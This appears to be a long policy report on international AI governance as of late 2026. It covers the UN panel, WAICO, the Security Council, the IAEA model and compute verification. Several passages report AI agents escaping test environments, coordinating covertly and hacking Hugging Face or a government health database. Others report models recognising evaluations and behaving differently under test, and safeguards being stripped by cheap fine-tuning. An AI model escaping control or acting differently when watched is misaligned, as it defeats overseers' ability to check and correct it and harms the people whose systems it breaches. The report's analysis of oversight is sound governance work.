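
Funders and customers can require compliance without a new statute. In November 2026 the US government made DNA screening a condition of federal life-science grants. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain certification under ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management. This made the standard mandatory in practice for parts makers that depended on the two companies. Berliner and Prakash review studies with conflicting results on whether certification alone made factories cleaner. The usefulness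 of requiring a certificate depends on the quality of the audit.

### Legal form and consequences

The table compares the main cases by legal form and by the consequences of falling short.

| Arrangement | Legal form | Who checks | Cost of falling short | Evidence of changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Voluntary code | The company itself | Pressure from other members | No faster fall in emissions |
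| Responsible Care after 2005 | Voluntary code | Outside auditors | A poor audit | Members polluted less than non-members |
| UN Global Compact | Voluntary principles | Nobody | Removal for failing to report | More policies and no fewer problems |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary pledge | Outside researchers | Bad publicity | 12 of 20 published a framework; effect uncertain |
| FATF recommendations | Non-binding | Experts from other governments | More expensive finance | New laws; uncertain effect on crime |
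| ICAO standards | Binding treaty with an opt-out | ICAO and foreign regulators | Lost routes | Reforms after downgrades |

Whether a commitment changes behaviour depends more on the consequences of breaking it than on whether it is legally binding. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has changed laws around the world without a treaty, while many binding treaties have achieved little. Responsible Care was a voluntary code both before and after 2005, and the main difference was that outsiders began to check whether companies complied.

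In both the FATF and aviation cases, the standards are detailed enough for examiners to grade compliance, and the examiners do not work for the country under review. Somebody also controls access to something the country badly wants, such as foreign banking or American airports, and has its own reasons for withholding it. Banks want to avoid fines and the FAA wants to protect passengers, so neither has to be persuaded to make a sacrifice for the common good. A country that reforms can regain what it lost. The Seoul commitments have outside examiners of a sort, but nobody yet withholds anything valuable from a company with a poor framework.

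Most of these consequences still depend on law. Banks fear the FATF's list largely because national law punishes them for handling criminal money, and the FAA can restrict an airline because Congress gave it the power. These domestic laws bind banks and airlines, not the governments whose conduct they influence.

However, the threat of a penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hoffman and colleagues found that successful treaties seem to work more through shared norms and social pressure than through long legal processes. The FATF and aviation are also famous because they worked. Similar schemes that failed get less attention, so these two cases do not show how often the method succeeds.

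The method is hardest to use against the countries that control the markets. American banks can put pressure on a small state that it cannot return. Aviation is a partial exception, because even the United States can come under this kind of pressure when several large markets close at about the same time. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and European regulators soon followed. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, grounded it only on 13 March.

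## The powers of today's international AI bodies

No international AI body yet has the outside examiners and serious consequences that help enforce aviation standards and the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). By the end of 2026, governments had set up a scientific panel, a yearly dialogue, a series of summits, a network of testing institutes and a new organisation with its own treaty. None of these can order a government or a company to change how it builds or uses AI.

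### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the panel's design in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its experts synthesise existing research into an annual report on AI's risks, opportunities and impacts. Between reports they can publish thematic briefs, which receive less scientific checking. The panel has no power to demand a company's records.

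The obvious model for the AI panel was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and a full cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel instead reports every year, and governments have no such role. Developing countries had wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel, but richer countries fiercely opposed it. The panel's design makes it faster and harder for a government to distort. It also makes the panel easier to ignore, because a government that dislikes its findings can say that it never agreed to them, which is hard to do after approving an IPCC summary.

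Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Four members cannot outvote the other 36, and a panel without industry experts would know less about the newest models, so rules on conflicts of interest matter more than the number of industry members. The resolution did not specify how to write those rules. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides on such rules.

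The governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete over AI as donor money shrinks, and some lobby governments for mandates at one another's expense. The governments therefore limited the UN's role to administrative and logistical support.

The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026 and, in September, a brief on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises the brief's central incident, in which a swarm of agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel published its account about two months later, which would be impossible on the IPCC's schedule.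 But for incidents like this the panel depends on what companies and other investigators choose to disclose.

### The Global Dialogue and the coming review

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every UN member. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. A five-minute speech from each delegation would have taken more than 13 hours in total. A meeting of this size can show where governments stand, but it has little time to negotiate a text. Its formal product is a summary by the two co-chairs.

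According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a training network, an AI fund and an environmental transparency initiative at the meeting. Governments and companies can choose whether to join these. UNICEF, France and Spain also formed a coalition on child safety.

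Oweke told Stokel-Walker that the UN's arrangements are unlikely to change much in the short run. He sees only one opportunity, in 2027 or 2028, for governments to review the panel and the dialogue and give them "more teeth" to work on norms and principles. Those dates fit the General Assembly's planned review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that called for both bodies.

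The panel and the dialogue would both remain advisory even with a wider mandate. The General Assembly can only make recommendations to states on a subject like AI, so it cannot give either body the power to bind them. It could ask the dialogue to negotiate principles and the panel to report on whether states follow them. That would make the arrangement more like the FATF's, but banks and regulators would not yet have a reason to penalise a country with a poor report.

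The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so it could lose a vote on widening the mandates, as it lost the vote on the panel's members. Governments also do not have to wait for the review, because any member can propose a resolution at any time. Oweke notes that the United States produced the UN's first resolution on AI and that China followed.

### Summits, testing institutes and the ITU's commission

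The AI summits have even less structure, with no treaty or permanent secretariat. Governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The host government invites the participants, chooses the theme and leads the drafting of a declaration, which any participant can decline to sign. The United States and the United Kingdom declined in Paris. They endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but its commitments were voluntary.

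The summits have produced the Seoul commitments and the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by independent experts. Each host can change the subject, which is a weakness of the format. The theme moved from safety at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. No summit has been responsible for checking whether participants kept their promises from the previous one.

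The network of national AI institutes does more technical work. Nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 and have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founder. The members compare methods for testing AI models and have run joint exercises, but their shared mission statement creates no legal duties.

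Access to a company's unreleased models generally requires the company's agreement. The EU is the main exception, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. The Commission cannot give the network that power. The network can still coordinate on common test methods, which does not require the power to punish.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched its AI for Good Global Commission around the time of the Geneva meetings. According to Stokel-Walker, the commission has more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Amazon, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. At their first meeting, the members called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI. The ITU is based on a treaty, and its radio-frequency rules bind member states, but the commission can only advise.

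The ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, argues that technical standards can turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements. An ITU standard for AI would do so only if a legislature, regulator or large customer required it, as regulators do with standards in aviation.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2024. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted one on AI ethics in 2021. Neither is binding, though UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit new recommendations to their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done. A government can meet the reporting requirement by stating that it has taken no action.

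### What WAICO is for

Unlike all of these bodies, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has its own founding treaty. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although Guterres attended the signing.

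According to a commentary by the international lawyer Magliveras, Article 2 of the WAICO agreement sets out four purposes: making AI available to everyone, widening cooperation, narrowing the gap between countries with and without the technology, and dealing jointly with its risks. Under Article 3, WAICO is to match members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them, help countries train people, and encourage joint research and open-source software. It is also to coordinate members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to promote convergence with the UN's work.

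Article 3 limits WAICO's work to civilian AI. This makes agreement easier but leaves out the uses that worry rival governments most. Civilian and military uses of a dual-use technology are also hard to separate. For example, WAICO could help a member train engineers in image recognition for farming, and the same engineers could later work on targeting for the army.

None of the listed functions involves inspecting a member, ordering it to change a policy or penalising it. China's state broadcaster, CCTV (2026), cited unnamed official sources as saying that WAICO is a platform for exchange and cooperation, and that joining would not affect a country's dealings with outsiders or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves some room for necessary constraints, but a government would probably not read it as a warning.

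Magliveras thinks WAICO might nonetheless issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. This seems doubtful, because an international organisation has only the powers its members have given it, and a mandate to coordinate rules does not include the power to impose them. Members that wanted binding AI rules would probably have to amend the agreement or negotiate a new one.

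The agreement will create some binding duties once it is in force, but they concern how the organisation is run. Members will have to pay annual contributions, and any member that wants to leave will have to give at least a year's notice and settle what it owes. A treaty can therefore found an organisation without giving it any control over how members develop or use AI.

### How WAICO would vote

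WAICO has two organs, a Council in which the member states take decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Under Article 7, two-thirds of all members must be present for the Council to take a valid decision. The Council must first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

With 29 members, a two-thirds quorum is 20. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, a decision needs 14 votes to reach two-thirds. Magliveras gives 13, but that is only 65% of 20.

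| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The first row matters because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. With two members present, a two-thirds majority would require both votes, since two-thirds of two is 1.3. Magliveras warns that a Council of three could take a decision with a single vote in favour, but this could happen only if the other member present abstained and the Council left abstentions out of the count, as the UN General Assembly does. Abstentions would then lower the other figures in the table too.

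The broader worry about a very small Council is still reasonable, because the first few members could settle the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions before most signatories join. This gives the other signatories a reason to ratify early. China would have no veto under these rules, and in a full Council of three the other two could outvote it. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters and supplying much of the technology.

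### WAICO's money and members

The Council will set each member's contribution using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. There are ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider how developed a country is and how much it can afford.

WAICO can also take money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and it can earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. This safeguard is sensible but will be hard to apply if a company offers to fund training on its own products. WAICO will presumably receive many such offers because it matches buyers with suppliers.

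Eight more states signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the resulting 37 signatories. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that they hold nearly half the world's land and people, but their share of the world's population is closer to 40% by current figures. No EU member has signed, and neither have the United States, India or Japan.

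China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, but he did not name the 38th. No second ratification had been reported by early December, so the agreement was not in force. WAICO did not yet exist in law when Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) announced its creation in July.

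The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2026, although Magliveras writes that nobody has. That gave the convention one ratification, the same number as the WAICO treaty. WAICO needs only two more and could start work long before the convention binds anyone, partly because WAICO's members would commit to much less.

SESEC asks whether WAICO's open membership will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards by default. Most members have limited AI expertise, so Chinese companies are well placed to supply both the systems and the specifications. Members could adopt Chinese standards without any rule requiring it, because a ministry that trains its staff to use one company's models and builds its services around them will find it expensive to switch.

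Access to training and technology may still be a good reason for a country with few computers and engineers to join WAICO. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan said in Shanghai that it could become a leading institution in global AI. Members can fairly judge it by whether they gain skills and services they would otherwise lack, but there is no evidence on that yet.

### The Security Council briefing

The UN Security Council could oblige every state to act on AI. It can adopt binding decisions, as it did with Resolution 1540, if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) uses its veto.

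On 23 September 2026, France, which held the Council presidency, convened ministers for a briefing on the most advanced AI models. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The timing helped France's case, because the UN panel had just published its account of the OpenAI agents, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that another had accessed a government database of health statistics.

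France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The argument resembles the one behind Resolution 1540, which also dealt with dangerous technology reaching people outside governments.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance". The Chinese ambassador took the opposite position. In July, President Xi had called WAICO an answer to the Global South and a way to unite countries in developing and governing AI. China has so far supported global governance through an organisation that has no power over its members, so it is unclear whether China would accept more intrusive rules for its own companies. The question did not arise in September because the United States was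 opposed. The Council held a briefing, and no binding decision on AI was known to have followed by early December.

| Body | Legal basis | Who takes part | Output | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | 40 experts | Annual reports, briefs | Nothing |
| Global Dialogue | The same resolution | UN members, companies, civil society | Co-chairs' summary | Nothing |
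| AI summits | Host's invitation | Governments, companies, experts | Declarations, pledges | Nothing |
| Network of AI institutes | Mission statement | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Test methods, joint exercises | Nothing |
| AI for Good Global Commission | ITU initiative | More than 40 founding members | Advice, calls for action | Nothing |
| WAICO | Treaty, not yet in force | 38 founding members by China's count | Training, matchmaking, coordination | Contributions from members, once in force |
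| Security Council | UN Charter | 15 states, five with a veto | A briefing on AI safety | Action by every UN member, if no veto |

### The weapons talks

Magliveras argues that the UN's AI initiatives cannot lead to binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. This is broadly right for civilian AI, but for weapons, states have spent years discussing a possible treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

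On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted a report covering three years of meetings on autonomous weapons, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). On 11 November, Hickok and colleagues wrote that the group was advancing towards a legally binding instrument. Less than two weeks later, Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the convention's parties had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one because the United States and Russia opposed it. The parties decide by consensus, so either country could have blocked the mandate alone.

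Joining an AI organisation is weak evidence that a government will accept limits. In July, for example, Russia signed the WAICO agreement, which placed no limits on its armed forces. Four months later, it opposed talks that might have restricted their weapons.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States has been more willing to deal directly with China. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal.

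Limiting the incident channel to two governments lets them keep sensitive information between themselves. Both gain if a quick message stops one from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 served a similar purpose. It did not limit either side's weapons, and an incident channel does not by itself slow AI development or let anyone inspect a laboratory. Other countries cannot use the channel, although an agent that escapes from an American or Chinese company may do its damage elsewhere, as Australia found.

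### How much the UN's breadth is worth

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The UN's supporters say no club of rich states can offer this range of voices. Guterres argued in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology.

Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, accepts that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them, but thinks the UN can make sure the rest of the world has some say in a race that will affect it. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that governments should act nationally where that is enough and leave cross-border problems to the UN. Her example is detecting AI incidents and sharing information about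 them, so that each country does not have to build its own monitoring system.

A shared system is probably the most promising idea, since the United States and China have already accepted a version of it between themselves. It would also have helped Australia. But it would still need companies to report their failures, which the UN cannot force them to do. Oweke complains that companies call for governments to unite on AI safety but have not participated meaningfully when the UN discusses it.

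Hickok and colleagues see a growing international convergence around AI governance based on human rights. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which proposed an international panel on AI to the UN in 2023 and so has some stake in the panel's success. The number of UN texts and bodies on AI has grown, but there is less evidence of agreement. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, voted against the panel's membership and warned the Security Council against global governance of AI.

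American opposition rests partly on rivalry with China and partly on the argument, which Kratsios made in New Delhi in February, that bureaucracies and centralised control would keep people from benefiting from AI. A slow or badly designed global regulator could do harm, but none of the present bodies controls anything. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what they might lead to, since voluntary norms sometimes become binding, and a majority in the Assembly could widen the bodies' mandates in 2027 or 2028 against American wishes.

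Oweke thinks any UN role beyond convening discussions depends on persuading the US government and its allies to invest in the institution, which he calls "an extremely uphill task". Guterres has continued to press for more, and in Barbados on 23 November 2026 he called for a framework for AI with independent oversight. A Secretary-General can put such a proposal on the agenda, but only governments can give an overseer access to laboratories. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to grant that access.

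## What an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would need

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can enter plants and laboratories, measure the nuclear material inside and report breaches, which may reach the UN Security Council. People who want a stronger AI body often take the agency as their model. But it acquired these powers over four decades, and states had to consent at every stage.

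### Where the agency's authority comes from

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 as part of a plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Its founding treaty, the IAEA's Statute (1956), entered into force on 29 July 1957. The Statute puts promotion first, directing the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. The agency must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance serves no military purpose. Joining did not oblige a state to open its plants to the agency's checks, known as safeguards, which applied only to projects the agency assisted and to others where the states involved asked for them.

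The IAEA's first safeguards, in 1959, covered just three tonnes of uranium for a Japanese research reactor. General rules followed in 1961, but only for reactors too small to run a commercial power station, and the Soviet Union opposed even these until 1963. The agency extended the rules to large reactors in 1964 and to other kinds of plant later in the decade, but a country could still accept inspectors at one reactor and refuse them at another.

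Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 5 March 1970, every party without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, it gets access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Each of these states must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which sets out what the state must declare and what inspectors may do. The IAEA's board approved the standard terms for these agreements in 1971.

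Iraq exposed the main weakness of these agreements. Inspectors had regularly checked the material that Iraq declared and found none missing. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge manufacturing, and admits inspectors to more places at short notice. The protocol is optional, and in about 2021 the IAEA counted 136 states with one in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

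The IAEA has little power to punish. Inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, now made up of 35 states. The board calls on the offender to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also withdraw the agency's help and suspend the offender's membership privileges. Harsher penalties, such as economic sanctions, are up to the Security Council or individual governments.

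### North Korea and Iran

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and within months IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It refused them access to two waste sites, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the programme for some years. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. The IAEA was left without access to the country, and its safeguards report for 2019 described monitoring developments and staying ready to verify the programme if it ever could (IAEA, 2020).

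Iran stayed in the treaty. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 over hidden nuclear work, and the council ordered it to suspend uranium enrichment. The US Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) finds that Iran did not comply with most requirements of the council's 2006 to 2010 resolutions. Iran did accept limits and closer monitoring under a 2015 agreement that lifted sanctions, but it began to abandon the limits after the United States left the agreement in 2018.

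Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged ones since. In October 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that granting access was Iran's "legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran replied that talks on inspections could not proceed under threat of attack. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the exact location of one enrichment plant, which Iran declared just before the bombing. In November, four Western governments complained that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear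 sites*.

The inspectors detected the discrepancy in North Korea and can say fairly precisely what they no longer know about Iran, but they could not make either government let them in. Iran also told the agency that it was worried about information on its programme being "disclosed, misused or exploited". An AI company asked to show inspectors where it keeps its most valuable models would probably raise the same concern.

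These failures are better known than the many countries that are inspected and have no nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Safeguards are only part of the reason, since American security guarantees persuaded several allies that they did not need a bomb.

### Twelve years without a general duty

The IAEA existed for more than 12 years before the NPT obliged most of its members to accept full inspection. In that time it hired inspectors, wrote procedures and tested them on small reactors, so the treaty's negotiators could assign inspections to a working organisation.

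For AI, this suggests that governments could found an agency before they agree on binding limits. It might begin with research and training, and inspect only the data centres that states volunteered. This is a reasonable plan, but the agency would need to offer something comparable to the early IAEA's uranium and technical help, which many countries wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. Even then, a treaty might not follow. The NPT came about because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and a well-run inspectorate would not have replaced that shared interest.

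Twelve years is also a very long time in AI. On the same schedule, an agency founded in 2027 would get its treaty in late 2039.

### What nuclear inspectors measure

A safeguards agreement works because inspectors can measure the material needed to make a nuclear weapon. They measure it in "significant quantities". The IAEA's glossary, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

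The unit makes it possible to judge a stockpile quickly. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is consistent with Grossi's warning that it could be enough for ten bombs.

Inspectors check a plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Suppose a plant that handles plutonium starts the year with 50 kg, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 52 kg. By its records it should have 60 kg, so 8 kg is missing, which is one significant quantity.

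Some of this gap may be measurement error. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 4 kg, which is 0.5% of what the plant receives, a plant that has lost nothing will often appear to have lost or gained a few kilograms. Inspectors who accept a 5% chance of a false alarm should raise an alarm when more than about 6.6 kg (1.645 standard deviations) appears to be missing. They would then detect a theft of 8 kg about 64% of the time.

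At a plant ten times larger with the same percentage error, the standard deviation is 40 kg and the alarm sounds only above 66 kg. The chance of detecting a theft of 8 kg falls to about 7%, barely above the false alarm rate. Deterrence depends on the gap between these two rates, so the penalty needed to deter cheating is 1.7 times the gain at the smaller plant and about 41 times the gain at the larger one. This is why inspectors also use seals and cameras and calculate the material balance more often than once a year.

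Even the 8 kg figure is disputed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower. With a limit of 1 kg, inspectors at the smaller plant would detect a theft of that size only about 8% of the time. Nuclear accounting is therefore less exact than admirers of the IAEA sometimes suggest, although it is still based on a physical quantity.

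### What inspectors could count for AI

For AI, the nearest equivalent of plutonium is computing power (compute). A company needs large numbers of specialised chips to train a leading model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the supply of these chips is more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

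An agency could count chips, data centres or training runs. The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and several other rules and proposals set their threshold at 10²⁶.

These thresholds can be converted into numbers of chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it achieves 40% of that during training, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw perhaps 45 megawatts, more than 30,000 average American homes use. A site of that size is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company.

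An agency could therefore define a significant quantity of chips, such as 32,000 H100s or their equivalent. This figure would soon be out of date, unlike the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, which has stood for decades. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, 4,000 of the same chips would be enough after three years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that experts regularly lower the threshold, using broad tests of ability to see how much less compute new models need. This is workable, but each revision would bring more sites under inspection, and governments could dispute it.

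An inspector also cannot tell from a chip count what the chips are doing. A data centre that answers customers' questions can use about as much electricity as one that trains a new model. Belfield describes one possible check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip that is supposed to be idle does not answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets.

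Random checks of this kind can detect a large diversion with few tests. If a company diverted 32,000 of a million supposedly idle chips, sending puzzles to 100 chips at random would have a 96% chance of reaching at least one diverted chip. But the auditor can only test chips on the list, which may leave out smuggled ones. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in roughly two months if they all ended up in one place.

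### What copying does to the analogy

A trained model's weights are a file, and a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive. Material accounting detects the theft of plutonium because less of it remains, but it would not detect the copying of a model, because the original is left untouched.

Many developers also publish their models' weights on purpose. According to Gomes, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and ordinary computers can run compressed versions of some. Users can alter these models cheaply. In one experiment that Gomes cites, researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents, which involves too little computation for compute thresholds to catch.

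An agency that tracks compute could oversee the development of the most advanced AI models much better than the spread of existing ones. Anyone can copy a released model, which they can't do with enriched uranium, so inspectors would have nothing left to guard after a release. Oversight would still be worthwhile because someone has to train the model first, and the agency might delay that training or insist on precautions.

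Published weights also weaken the bargain an agency could offer. A country that can download a good model for free has less reason to accept inspectors in return for help with AI. It would still need chips to train a leading model of its own, and Gomes cites a finding that only 30 countries had public cloud regions offering the processors used for AI.

Gomes wants to govern the hardware, for instance with chips that keep a secure record of what they have run. This would help with large runs, but less with alterations that need so little computing that an old or uncontrolled chip will do.

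### Which methods are ready

Verification methods are more developed for buildings than for computations. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, want a system that could halt all training above a threshold. They acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready for use.

| Method | What it would establish | Readiness | Main gap |
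|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | Usable now | No view of what the chips compute |
| Inspection on site | How many chips are there, and of what type | Usable now, with consent | Undeclared sites |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | Feasible if manufacturers cooperate | Chips already sold or smuggled |
| Random puzzles | Whether a chip is idle, as declared | Research proposal | Needs a complete list of chips |
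| Secure records on the chip | Whether a job matches its description | Components exist, but no system at scale | Older chips |
| Tamper-proof compute caps | That a chip cannot join an oversized run | Not ready | New hardware, and attempts to defeat it |
| Tests of finished models | What a model can do | In use, with companies' consent | Models may recognise the test |

The last gap is that AI models, unlike plutonium, can behave differently under inspection. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. If a model performs worse in a test than in use, inspectors with full access can still reach the wrong conclusion. Rost argues that any oversight depends on the overseer's ability to judge what it oversees, and that more disclosure does not solve the problem once that ability is gone.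 An agency therefore has good reason to measure inputs such as chips in addition to testing models, even though inputs are a cruder guide to danger.

An agency could begin with the first two methods in the table as soon as some states agreed to host it. These would be enough to check a promise about the number and size of data centres, but the agency could not check a promise about what happens inside them until the methods further down the table were available.

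### Four designs and the power each would hold

The best-known proposal is an inspectorate. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for something like an IAEA for the most powerful AI systems. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would check whether countries' AI rules met common safeguards, while national regulators would deal with the companies. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share benefits. Belfield expects the agency to develop in steps, from joint testing by the network of national AI institutes to monitoring and eventually trial inspections of data centres. Some of the foundation for this plan has since weakened. The American executive order he counted on is no longer in force, and the network has dropped "safety" from its name.

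A second design would rely on trade restrictions instead of the Security Council for enforcement. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify jurisdictions instead of companies. A country would pass if its laws met agreed standards for civilian AI and it enforced them. Members' own laws would ban imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and would ban selling those countries the chips and other inputs needed to develop AI. The proposal is explicitly based on the bodies that oversee aviation and efforts against money laundering. Belfield would support his inspectorate in a similar way with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that met the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

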